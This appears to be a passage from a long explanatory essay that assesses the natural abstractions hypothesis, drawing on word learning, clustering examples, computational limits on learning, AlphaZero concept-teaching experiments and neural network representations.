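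Well-chosen images can therefore convey far more than one bit each, but still not enough for an unrestricted learner. Five one-megabyte images contain 40 million bits in total, while specifying an arbitrary rule takes 2^8,000,000 bits. The third step holds as long as "a small number" can mean thousands.

### Dogs, pencils and undetached dog parts

Johnson and Suanda (2025) note that even when a parent names an apple in plain view, the child has to work out that "apple" doesn't mean fruit, stem or apple slice. Bloom gives a longer list of possible meanings for "dog" when an adult says it while pointing at Fido. The word could mean poodle, animal, brown or tail, but it could also mean the front half of a dog, all dogs and all pencils, or dogs until the year 2000 and pigs after that. His last candidate, "undetached dog parts", adapts an example that the philosopher W. V. Quine published in 1960.

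Quine's candidate is the hardest to exclude by pointing. Every image of a whole dog is also an image of undetached dog parts, so no set of labelled images can separate the two meanings. But for the same reason the two meanings carry the same information, and under the discreteness claim, variables that carry the same information count as one abstraction. Defenders of the claim therefore don't have to explain why children choose one meaning over the other.

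"Dogs and pencils" is different because a single picture of a pencil would exclude it, but children never seem to need that picture. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe an approach in which learners first rule out meanings that match no natural concept they have, and then use examples to narrow down the rest. Fruit, apple and stem would all survive the first stage because they are ordinary concepts. A discrete set of concepts would therefore explain why nobody considers "dogs and pencils", but the child would still have to choose among the ordinary meanings.

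### Few candidates need not mean gaps

The last step is the weakest, because people can also learn quickly from a continuum. Suppose a teacher calls a day hot if its temperature is above some threshold between 0 and 40 °C. A learner asks whether 20 °C is hot, then asks about the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Five answers narrow the threshold to a range of 1.25 degrees. If all temperatures are equally common and the learner guesses the middle of that range, they will disagree with the teacher about at most 1.6% of days.

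There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label any five temperatures in only six ways, because everything above the threshold gets one label and everything below it gets the other. Unrestricted rules could label them in 32 ways. Fast learning requires this kind of restriction on how the candidates can label examples, but it doesn't require gaps between the candidates. Agreement to within 1.6% is good enough for most conversations.

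The two possibilities differ in what should happen after the first few examples. If meanings are discrete, a learner who has found the right one will agree with the teacher about every later case. If meanings depend on thresholds, each further answer halves the remaining disagreement but never removes it. Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts of common animals vary, so agreement is incomplete, but this variation is consistent with either several distinct variants or a smooth spread.

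### Where the narrowing comes from

According to the fourth step, the world narrows the candidates, but some of the narrowing may come from the learner. Bloom reviews evidence that two- and three-year-olds assume a new word for an object refers to the whole object, and extend it to other objects of the same kind, often by shape. When the same children sort objects into piles, they put a dog with its bone. They notice that dogs and bones go together, but they don't consider "dog or bone" as a possible meaning of a word. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from an assumption about words, which a mind from another species might not share.

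Bloom doubts that children follow exactly these rules, because they soon learn words that break them, such as "milk", "Fred", "forest" and "uncle". In one study of 45 children aged 20 months, only about half of their nouns referred to basic kinds of object. He proposes instead that grammar helps children learn what words mean. A count noun, as in "a dog", suggests a kind of individual, while a mass noun, as in "some milk", suggests a kind of stuff. He considers these cues crucial but not sufficient. A mind that knew no human grammar would lack them, even if it saw the same dogs.

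He also argues that some constraints must exist before children learn any words. If children discovered from their vocabulary that words name whole objects, they would have to learn that vocabulary without the constraint. But the constraints need not be innate, because a child could learn to see the world as whole objects by watching objects move, which is the kind of unlabelled learning Wentworth and Lorell have in mind.

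Comparisons with machines offer some evidence that the learner matters. Zhou, Feinman and Lake write that neural networks typically need more data than people to learn a new concept, and more training on the specific task, although some models trained on both images and text generalise impressively. If the world's structure alone narrowed down the possible concepts, a network that had seen enough of the world should learn new words as fast as a child. But networks and children also have very different experience, so this evidence is weak.

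Another possibility is that people can learn a new concept from a few examples mainly because of the concepts they learned earlier. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post argued that anyone who learns "dog" from five examples already knows about animals, heads, eyes and legs, and needs to notice only a few differences from other mammals. They guessed that functioning vision reduces the figure of 2^8,000,000 to something like 2^10,000, and that knowledge of mammals reduces it to around 2^8.

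Eight yes-or-no attributes distinguish 256 kinds of animal, but there are 2^256 ways to divide those kinds into dogs and non-dogs. Someone learning the word "dog" therefore also needs a rule about how words use attributes. If each word fixes some attributes and ignores the rest, there are only 6,561 possible meanings. If "dog" fixes four attributes and the other four vary at random, there is about a 77% chance that five examples will show all four varying, and the learner will then have exactly the right meaning.

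This explains how someone can learn "dog" so quickly, but it leaves open why people share the concepts "leg" and "fur". They might share them because the world repeats the relevant patterns or because human visual systems are alike, and we would expect fast word learning in either case.

The argument supports redundancy more directly than it supports gaps. Wentworth and Lorell stress that people agree on what "dog" means although they have seen different dogs. The meaning must then be something one can estimate from any typical set of dogs, which is close to the definition of a redundant variable. They add that if a meaning should include everything one can learn from a typical set, it will be a natural latent, provided one exists. They admit that this looks circular, because picking a typical set of dogs requires knowing what a dog is.

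### Circular definitions with isolated solutions

Their answer to the circularity is also an argument for discreteness. Clustering algorithms are circular in the same way, since they use the centres to choose the members and the members to set the centres. Wentworth compares this to a pair of equations, x = f(y) and y = g(x). If the equations are x = 2y and y = x/2, the second repeats the first, and every point on a line is a solution. But x = 2y and y = 3 − x have exactly one solution, x = 2 and y = 1, and x = y² and y = x have exactly two, x = y = 0 and x = y = 1.

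Substituting one equation into the other gives a single condition, x = h(x). A solution is isolated if a small change in x changes h(x) by a different amount, because the two sides then no longer match. Wentworth expects the equations behind concepts such as "dog" to have isolated solutions.

The clustering algorithm described earlier, k-means (k is the number of clusters), gives a small example of this. Suppose we run it with k = 2 on the four corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high. The error is the sum of the squared distances from each corner to the centre of its cluster.

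| Split | Squared error | Result of reassigning the corners |
|---|---|---|
| Left pair and right pair | 1 | Unchanged |
| Top pair and bottom pair | 4 | Unchanged |
| One corner and the other three (4 ways) | 3.33 | Becomes left and right |
| The two diagonals | 5 | A tie, since both centres are in the middle |

In the left–right split, each corner is half a unit from its centre, so the error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. In the top–bottom split, each is 1 unit from its centre, so the error is 4. Reassigning each corner to its nearest centre leaves either split unchanged, and small movements of the corners don't change which corners go together. The two splits are also very different concepts, because knowing whether a corner is on the left doesn't help predict whether it is at the top.

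An algorithm that starts with two randomly chosen corners as its centres will reach the left–right split two times in three. Two such algorithms will agree about 56% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect minds to choose from a short list of possibilities and often choose the same one, although they expect more agreement than this.

The list can grow long as the data become more complicated. If ten such rectangles lie far apart and the algorithm looks for 20 clusters, it can split each rectangle either way, which gives at least 1,024 solutions.

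### Circles and thermometers

The ring of evenly spaced points from earlier has no isolated solutions, because the algorithm leaves a cut along any diameter unchanged. Rotating the dividing line by one degree rotates both centres by one degree, so the algorithm's two steps don't determine the line's angle, just as x = 2y and y = x/2 don't determine x and y because they are the same equation.

A defender could reply that perfect circles are rare, because almost any unevenness would break the symmetry and leave a few isolated solutions. That is true, but isolated solutions for one observer's data don't guarantee a discrete set across observers.

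If daily temperatures where someone lives are spread evenly from 0 to 40 °C, k-means with two clusters has only one solution, with centres at 10 and 30 °C and a boundary at 20 °C. Where temperatures range from 1 to 41 °C, the only solution has its boundary at 21 °C. Each climate therefore gives a single concept of a hot day, but that concept shifts continuously as the climate varies. The rectangle avoids this because there is empty space between its corners, so observers with slightly different data still group them the same way.

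Redundancy can help create such empty space. Suppose two equally common kinds of animal differ by one standard deviation in each of many features, and the features vary independently within each kind. Someone who uses one feature to tell the kinds apart will be wrong 31% of the time. With 25 features the error falls to 0.6%, and with 100 it falls to about three in ten million. Two people who use separate sets of 25 features will disagree about 1.2% of the animals. The more features differ between the kinds in this way, the fewer animals fall near the boundary.

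But this works only if there are two kinds to begin with. If the features all reflect body size, and size varies continuously, then looking at more features just gives a more precise estimate of size. Redundancy makes the existing structure easier to see, whether that is a set of separate kinds or a continuum.

The choice of features also matters. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post objected that someone who sorts animals by genome, fur and bark is already using knowledge of dogs, since there are nearly infinitely many features they could have used. Wentworth agreed that the equations don't determine which features to use. He relies on most large and varied sets of features producing the same clusters.

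The rectangle example partly supports him. If an observer measures width in units four times as large, the rectangle is half a unit wide and the error of the top–bottom split falls from 4 to 0.25. That split is now the better one, but the same two splits still reproduce themselves. Changing the units changes which concept is preferable without adding intermediate ones. However, adding new features could produce a different list of concepts.

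### Needing the same information

The case for shared needs starts from how little information reaches distant places. Minds also can't remember everything, and often don't know in advance what they will need to predict. In Wentworth and Lorell's illustration, Alice draws green and purple lines at random. She sends Bob a copy of only the green lines, and he adds purple lines of his own. Carol has seen Alice's picture and must make predictions about Bob's, without knowing which part of it will matter. She should remember Alice's green lines and forget the purple ones. Any summary of Alice's picture that keeps everything relevant to Bob's must contain enough to reconstruct the green lines, whatever Carol's goals are.

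The conclusion depends on Carol's uncertainty about what she will be asked. If she knew she would be asked only about the left half of Bob's picture, she could forget the green lines on the right. If she knew it would be the left 60%, she would need a slightly larger summary. The best summaries for minds with different specific needs could therefore form a continuous range.

Wentworth and Lorell also concede that this argument doesn't account for dogs. The information that all dogs share includes a genome far too large for anyone to remember and hard to discover by looking at dogs. It is an open question why people still find it useful to organise their thinking around this information without knowing most of it.

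### A game with 36 pixels

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds learn the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't learn "blue", and a tarantula won't learn "Bulgaria" even if it is exposed to information about the country. He thinks that if supporters of natural abstractions treat every such case as an exception, they come close to claiming only that identical systems learn identical abstractions.

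Harwood isolates the role of goals with an imaginary game on a board of six by six pixels, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, it scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. With enough memory, it could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. Harwood expects that an agent limited to a short program would instead learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second agent is identical except that it scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. He expects it to learn "rim" and "inner square".

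The two pairs of categories are independent, since the top half contains half of the inner square and half of the rim. There are about 34 billion ways to divide the board in two, and one could invent a scoring rule that makes any of them useful. If two rules differ by one pixel, the best categories also differ by one pixel. On a finer board, slightly different rules would produce something very close to a continuum of abstractions.

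But the board starts out random, so no pixel gives any information about another. The board contains no redundant information, so the agenda gives no reason to expect shared abstractions there. One commenter replied that the categories belong to the agents' goals rather than to their environment, and that this changes if both agents play on the same board, because each then has to predict the other. If one of the two agents has played alone and we don't know which, we could find out from any one of 18 of the 36 pixels on the finished board, so the board now contains redundant information about that agent's goal.

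Replying in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth accepts that minds must have mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions. He denies that they need the same senses or goals, provided that their goals reward general-purpose abilities and they develop those abilities. Humans can't see radio waves, for example, but found the concept useful once their technology improved. If capable minds with different goals failed to converge, he says, that would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis. He expects weaker minds to use only some of the natural abstractions, but thinks the hypothesis still makes a substantial prediction by ruling out that they use a continuum of abstractions.

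His reason is that thinking with natural abstractions takes little computation and gives correct results. A mind could instead simulate every particle, which would be correct but take an enormous amount of computation, or use a concept that doesn't fit the world and make bad predictions. Another commenter suggested that the strong version of the hypothesis then requires the amount of computation to be "punctuated", with few smooth gradients between abstractions that need little and those that need a lot.

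This would be enough for discreteness, but Wentworth's reply doesn't establish it. A mind might track a gear's speed multiplied by (T/300)^0.01, where T is the temperature in kelvin, and treat the result as the speed. If the gear warms from 300 to 330 kelvin, the error is less than 0.1%. This concept takes only slightly more computation than speed alone and is almost as accurate, so the mind has little reason to abandon it. Larger distortions would cause larger errors, which may be enough to make the mind separate speed from temperature, depending on how precisely it needs to predict.

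Harwood also reports a suggestion by the researcher Alex Altair that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, while large changes in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. This would be a good reason to expect similar minds to understand each other. It would also count against discreteness, which predicts that a small change in goals will usually leave the abstractions unchanged and occasionally change them abruptly.

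### Abstractions that depend on the observer

A related problem came up in a conversation between Wentworth and the researcher Martín Soto. Someone might care about where one particular gas particle will be, and not about pressure. The pressure gives almost no information about that particle's position, so it is unclear why they should track the pressure. Wentworth answered with the earlier point about chaos, that with realistic instruments no one can predict the particle's later position better than pressure, volume and temperature allow.

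Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed. They also agreed on a reason this might not matter much in practice. General intelligence is useful for some goals, such as winning a game whose players learn how to win only near the end and so have to prepare for many possibilities. Minds with such goals build instruments, such as thermal cameras, that reveal what their senses miss, so the sets of things they can measure grow and become more alike. Soto found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument for how alike they become.

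He also rejected the idea that defining a natural abstraction as one that is useful for many purposes avoids the dependence on observers. In the toy gear with four speeds and two temperatures, speed sorts the eight states into four pairs, which is one of 105 ways to pair them. Someone who tracks any one of these sortings can answer exactly 15 questions about the gear with certainty, counting questions as the same if they group the states in the same way. If every question matters equally, speed is therefore no more useful than the other 104 sortings. It stands out only because some questions come up more often than others, and this definition still requires an explanation of why those questions come up for observers in general.

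Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects some kinds of AI concepts to overlap with human concepts more than others. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because such thoughts help predict the natural world. He expects less overlap as the AI's concepts become more about what it can do.

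The gear example suggests that prediction and action aren't always separate. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post noted that a gear's rigidity lets someone both infer its motion from one part and turn the whole gear by pushing on one part. But the same commenter thought usefulness and predictability were different properties, and wanted a theory of abstraction that deals more with usefulness.

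### Physics at different scales

A critic writing in 2026 argues that even the gas doesn't come with a settled set of abstractions. To define its entropy, physicists count the microscopic states that match a given large-scale description. Positions and speeds are continuous, so physicists must first divide them into cells, and classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells. The choice of size is harmless because, for a given number of particles, making the cells smaller adds the same constant to the entropy at every temperature and volume, so the old and new entropies carry the same information. The choice of large-scale quantities is more serious, and it again raises the question of what observers can measure.

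The critic also notes that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas it reflects the molecules' average kinetic energy, but radiation has a temperature too. The definition of a natural latent allows for this, because the calculation that recovers the latent can differ from part to part. For example, a hot oven's temperature can be calculated from either the air or the radiation inside it.

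The critic claims more broadly that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, which don't blend smoothly into one another. For a car on a motorway, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for momentum differ by about five parts in a million billion, which no one could detect in everyday data. For a particle in an accelerator at 90% of the speed of light, they differ by more than a factor of two. Whether two abstractions are distinct therefore depends on the range of situations considered.

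If the critic is right, minds that operate at different scales may not share concepts. But a patchwork of separate theories would itself have gaps, so this objection weakens the case for convergence more than the case for discreteness.

### Too many natural abstractions

In *Take 4*, Steiner worried that there are many similar versions of "human values" to choose from. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively identifies the most natural version as the minimal latent of the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter objected that this is no longer what people wanted the AI to learn. The reply was that this latent captures what the different models of human values have in common and would be safe for an AI to pursue.

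Even if that is right, what the versions have in common depends on which versions one includes. If three people's values overlap on ten points, adding a fourth person might leave nine. Each group has a definite common core, but similar groups can have slightly different cores, so Steiner's problem still applies.

The same problem arises with dogs, without any disagreement about values, because groups such as grey dogs with three legs seem to have natural latents of their own. Ten dogs have 1,013 subsets with at least two members. Many of these subsets will share the same features, but the number of feature combinations still grows quickly. If a composite concept can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.5 billion possible concepts. No mind could learn them all, so the commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post who raised this problem asked for a principle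 that predicts which ones a mind will learn.

Plausibly, a mind should store a composite concept only if it predicts something beyond its own definition. If being grey and having three legs are unrelated to a dog's other features, a mind that already has "grey", "three-legged" and "dog" gains nothing by storing the combination. A dog's breed, however, does predict other features. Suppose two equally common breeds differ in five yes-or-no features. Describing those features one by one takes 5 bits per dog, but naming the breed takes 1 bit, so the concept of a breed saves 4 bits per dog.

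This removes most of the 3.5 billion composites, but how much a concept saves is a matter of degree. If grey dogs were slightly more likely to be deaf, "grey dog" would save a small fraction of a bit. A mind with more memory could store concepts that save less. The list would have a natural end only if there were a gap between the concepts that save a lot and those that save almost nothing.

Copying raises a similar objection. Alice's green lines are a natural latent between her picture and Bob's, although they are arbitrary and matter to nobody else. One reader took this to mean that natural latents don't capture the intuitive idea of a natural abstraction. Another answered that the arbitrary part is the choice to study those two pictures. If a whole movement of artists copied Alice's lines, and their paintings hung mostly in the homes of business owners, many more minds would have a use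 for the same lines, because visitors could infer something from them about the people who lived there.

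## Abstractions too complex for some minds to learn

Claim 1c, that general-purpose minds can learn the same natural abstractions, allows an exception for abstractions too complex for a given mind. An abstraction could be too complex because it takes too much memory to store, too many examples to learn or too much computation to work out. These limits have different consequences for the claim. A mind may also lack an abstraction for reasons unrelated to complexity.

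### Abstractions a mind has not met or does not need

Someone who lacks the concept of snow because they have never seen any only needs to see some to learn it. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood gives the similar case of a man from North Sentinel Island who has no concept of a laptop because his people avoid contact with outsiders. This isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis. It would be surprising only if he moved to a city, used a laptop ten hours a day as a programmer and still lacked the concept.

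A mind could learn other abstractions but has no use for them. Honeybees perform a particular dance when they have found flowers beyond a certain distance. People kept bees for thousands of years without this concept, and researchers needed years of study to acquire it. Harwood concludes that minds may converge only when one of them sets out to understand the other. That is a fair objection to the idea that minds share concepts by default. But claim 1c is about what minds can learn, and people did learn what the dance means once they tried.

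Steiner argues in *Take 5* that minds are lazy, so they will also miss abstractions they would find useful. Once a learner has one good way of solving a problem, it gains little from finding a second. In neural networks this is known as gradient starvation. Suppose a network is learning to tell dogs from cats, and training adjusts its weights in proportion to its remaining error. At first it gives the right answer a probability of 50%, so training pushes it strongly towards every useful feature. If it learns about ears first and reaches 99%, the push towards any other feature becomes fifty times weaker. The random starting weights may determine which feature it learns first, so a second network could rely on muzzles instead.

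Redundancy makes this case harmless. Ears and muzzles both indicate whether the animal is a dog, so the two networks track the same variable in different ways. Laziness is more harmful when two different variables solve the same task. If 99% of the fast gears in a workshop are also hot and 99% of the slow ones are cold, a learner that has to identify the fast gears can track temperature and nearly always be right. It then gains little by developing a separate concept of speed.

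Steiner distinguishes abstractions that are merely useful from vital ones, which certain tasks require. Training strongly pushes a network to learn the vital ones, and we can tell from its performance whether it has. But he suspects that the vital abstractions for dealing with people are basic ones such as "discrete object", and that "human values" is far too specific to be among them. Wentworth replies that he means something between useful and vital. A natural abstraction should be one that distributed systems converge on under local selection pressures, which excludes useful structures that a local search can't reach. This answers the objection partly by including the limits of local search in the definition. It is then an open question whether evolution and neural network training, which search in different ways, reach the same abstractions.

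A more thorough search would help, but Steiner notes that networks pushed to explore often forget their old method when they find a better one, and that searching all the possibilities may turn up strange solutions nobody wants.

### Summaries too large to remember

Wentworth and Lorell put the consensus genome of dogs at about 1.2 gigabytes, far more than a person can memorise. Reading its roughly 2.4 billion letters aloud at one per second, without sleeping, would take 76 years. A cheap memory card could hold it many times over, so this is a limit of human brains, not of minds in general.

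Wentworth uses the DNA of trees to explain why something so large can still be a natural abstraction. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything elsewhere. But in a world with many related trees, we can examine some to learn what to expect in the others. Since the trees vary, the summary they share is a probability distribution over sequences, which can be much larger than any one sequence. If 30 positions in the genome each come in two variants, there are over a billion possible combinations, and a complete table needs a probability for each, although 30 numbers are enough if the positions vary independently.

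### Referring to a summary without knowing its value

Wentworth replies to the size problem by distinguishing between realising that a variable exists and knowing its value. People can ask what the distribution of tree DNA would let them predict, and plan how to estimate it, without storing the distribution itself. He compares this to having a pointer without following it. The distinction also explains why people kept their concept of a tree when they found that wood is made of cells.

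One could argue that being able to refer to an abstraction counts as having it. An abstraction is a summary F(X), and the function F can be much simpler than its value. For example, "Sequence a thousand dogs and record the most common letter at each position" is a short description of a function whose value fills a gigabyte. Anyone who understands the description knows which summary it refers to, and could look up any part of the value in a database.

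But that person still can't predict the next letter of a dog's DNA without looking it up. "Whatever that machine is thinking about" may refer to something definite, yet it conveys nothing about the machine's concepts. If being able to refer to a concept were enough to have it, anyone who could say this phrase would have all the machine's concepts, and claim 1c would be trivially true. "The dog genome" is better because the speaker can recognise dogs and knows roughly how to get from dogs to the genome. A reasonable minimum is that a mind can pick out instances of an abstraction and learn more about it by examining them. Redundancy makes this easier, since any large and varied group of dogs will do.

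Other abstractions have a small value but a long rule for computing it. Whether a photograph shows a dog is a single bit, but a network that computes it from the pixels may need millions of weights. A mind too small to hold such a rule can't sort new photographs, even if it can refer to dogs clearly. Harwood's tarantula, which can't learn "Bulgaria", has this problem. Wentworth's reply therefore works for abstractions with large values but not for those with long rules.

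### Too many examples

Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, added a weakness to the reviewers' list in a comment on the 2023 review. She argued that if the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, the agenda has to cover learning itself, including how many examples and how much computation each abstraction requires. These are the central questions of learning theory.

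Even a very simple abstraction can be hard to learn because it requires so many examples. Suppose a hidden label is either "high" or "low", and each observation independently matches it 50.001% of the time. A majority vote over ten billion observations gives the right label about 98% of the time, but collecting them at one per second would take 317 years. A majority vote over a million observations is right 50.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

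As with the patches of the gear, whether the label is redundant depends on how many observations each part contains. A machine that processes billions of records could therefore find information that is repeated throughout the world but that a person would not notice.

Kosoy also outlines an informal conjecture that two agents of a certain kind, living in the same universe with access to similar information, should eventually arrive at similar beliefs. Whatever stage one agent's beliefs reach, the other's should catch up, though possibly much later than anyone cares about, particularly if one of the agents learns slowly. She considers this insufficient for natural abstractions because the agents would agree only about what the world is like and could still organise their beliefs differently. She suggests that efficient learning may require a compact language in which complex ideas are built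 from simpler ones, and that agents might also agree at that level.

### Too much computation

Chan, Lang and Jenner give an example in which the obstacle is computation, rather than memory or a lack of examples. A *one-way permutation* is a function f that rearranges a set of values and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Since f only rearranges the values, f(X) determines X, so the two contain the same information. But someone who sees only f(X) can't work out X in practice.

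A small version of the function raises 2 to the power x, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. As x goes from 1 to 10, the results are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each number appears exactly once. Given the result 6, you can easily find that x was 9 by trying all ten possibilities. With a suitable 600-digit prime in place of 11 and a suitable base in place of 2, a computer can still calculate the result with a few thousand multiplications, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover x in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist, and a large quantum computer could recover x with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. What a mind can learn may therefore depend on the kind of computer it runs on, as well as how big it is.

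Suppose one part of a system displays x and another displays f(x). Then x and f(x) are each an exact natural latent over the two parts. The distance between them, measured by conditional entropy, is zero, so they count as one abstraction. But if Alice thinks in terms of x and Bob in terms of f(x), Alice can easily work out Bob's variable while Bob can't work out hers. The theorem that guarantees translation between them establishes only that the information is there. When Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem, Wentworth fully agreed that his results didn't account for how minds represent abstractions, and said this had become his main focus.

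Ordinary physics has a milder version of the same problem, even though dogs and gears aren't encrypted. In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at one time determines its exact state at every other time. Because of chaos, realistic observers lose track of the details, but an observer with perfect instruments and unlimited computing power would lose nothing. The theory therefore relies on observers being limited to explain why natural abstractions exist at all.

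In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the Game of Life. Its rules are simple, and an observer with unlimited computing power could just apply them to every cell. An observer with limited computing power does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they interact. A sufficiently powerful mind might therefore have no use for the concept of a glider, though a weaker one would depend on it. Because minds differ in computing power, either one may lack abstractions that the other uses.

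### Information that a limited mind can use

Mutual information can't represent these differences, because it assumes an observer who can compute anything. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020, called *predictive V-information*. It begins with a chosen family V of predictors, such as all those that finish within a second. The uncertainty about Y given X is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

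H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y|X).

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty, I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). Unlike mutual information, it can differ between X→Y and Y→X. With the 600-digit prime, x gives about 2,000 usable bits about f(x), but f(x) gives far less about x, though a quick test on f(x) does show whether x is even. Bob could therefore share one crude feature of Alice's concept without being able to learn the rest.

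*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains that computation can create information under this measure, which is impossible in the classical theory. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents usable without adding to them. The order in which a limited learner sees its data can also change what it learns.

*Epiplexity*, the measure that Finzi and colleagues introduce, is about how much structure a limited observer can extract from data. They consider programs that run within a time limit T and choose the program P that minimises

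|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X).

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the randomness that remains.

The dog genome shows how this relates to redundancy. Storing a thousand dogs' genomes separately, at 1.2 gigabytes each, takes 1,200 gigabytes. If each dog's differences from the consensus fit into 10 megabytes, a program that contains the consensus can store them all in about 11.2 gigabytes. The program now holds the repeated information, which counts as structure. With only one dog, including the consensus would save no space. A mind without room for the consensus can't compress the genomes this way, even if it can refer to "the dog genome".

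Finzi and colleagues also show that a limited observer can completely miss a simple pattern. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's ordinary entropy is only 256 bits. They prove that to a limited observer such a string looks almost entirely random and has almost no learnable structure, though strictly the theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer. The observer would therefore have no reason to suspect that there was anything to learn. A theorem about data with a lot of learnable structure would be more relevant to claim 1c, but here they prove only that, if one-way functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They acknowledge that this is very little compared with what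 some natural data seem to contain.

The one-way permutation makes what is formally one abstraction behave like two. Limits on computation can also make two things that are far apart look the same. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) studies a version of the KL divergence for quantum states. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two states can be infinitely far apart for an observer with unlimited computation and zero distance apart for one with limited computation. Discreteness requires wide gaps between abstractions, so whether a set is discrete may depend on how much computation the observer can do.

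### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If Alice tells Bob the value of x, he can confirm it by computing f(x), even though he could never have found it himself. With a teacher, a mind might likewise be able to learn an abstraction it couldn't have discovered alone, which would make claim 1c easier to satisfy.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They wanted to find concepts that the program used and people did not, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

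The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space of one of the network's layers. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through continuations and prefers one line of play to others. The researchers looked for a direction, involving as few activations as possible, along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the inferior ones at every step. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so by the standard formula the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker.

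Many of the directions they found were already familiar or applied only to a single position, so they filtered them in two ways.

The first filter, which removed 97.6% of the candidates, tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student for each concept was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves. It trained on positions that illustrated the concept and was then tested on positions it hadn't seen. Students trained on the illustrative positions improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 epochs of training, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play. At least for these networks, the concepts took far less training to learn from a teacher than to discover.

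The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong human players. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

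Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, most players would continue attacking on the kingside by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated plans like this.

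This is good evidence that people can learn some concepts they hadn't found themselves. It provides little evidence about what proportion of a machine's concepts are teachable, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn. The 97.6% isn't an estimate of the unteachable share either, since familiar and overly specific candidates also failed. There were only four participants, all exceptionally good at recognising patterns in chess, and matching AlphaZero's moves doesn't prove that they represented the concept in the same way. The novelty filter is also limited, because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games and doesn't measure what human players know.

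The concepts also often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas are relevant in which positions, and that these habits restrict them but not AlphaZero. If so, the grandmasters may have learned new combinations of abstractions they already had. An abstraction built from unfamiliar ideas could be much harder to teach.

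### How much two minds would share

Two minds can draw on the same discrete set of abstractions and still share few of the complex ones. Suppose there are 1,000 simple abstractions that both minds know and a million complex ones, of which each mind has room for 10,000. If they choose independently at random, they will share about 100 complex abstractions. Each mind then knows 11,000 abstractions and shares about 1,100 of them, or 10%, with the other, even though every abstraction is perfectly distinct from the rest.

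Real minds don't choose abstractions at random, and two minds would overlap much more if both chose the most useful ones. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says that similar senses and goals should push weaker minds towards similar subsets. He adds that a fully general and capable mind must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, though it may learn some only when it needs them. For such minds, claim 1c is nearly true by definition. But people may not be fully general in this sense, so what they could learn from a more capable AI remains an empirical question.

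A person who can't learn an AI's concept in full might still learn an approximation. If the concept combines 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts and the person can remember only 100, they must choose which ones to keep. Swapping one fact at a time can turn one selection into a completely different one, so the approximations could form something close to a continuum even if the original concept has no close neighbours. People would agree on an approximation only if some of the facts were much more useful to them than the rest.

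## What neural networks show about discrete concepts

Researchers can record every number that a trained neural network computes, so they can look for gaps between its concepts in a way they can't with people. But their experiments often merge two questions. One is whether different networks represent similar things, which matters for the claim that many minds converge. The other is whether those things are discrete.

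### Whether different networks represent similar things

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers represents the word as a list of numbers, called *activations*. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per layer, so each layer represents a word as a point in a 768-dimensional space. The fifth number in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another, so researchers usually compare the distances between words. If one network places "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", they check whether the other does too.

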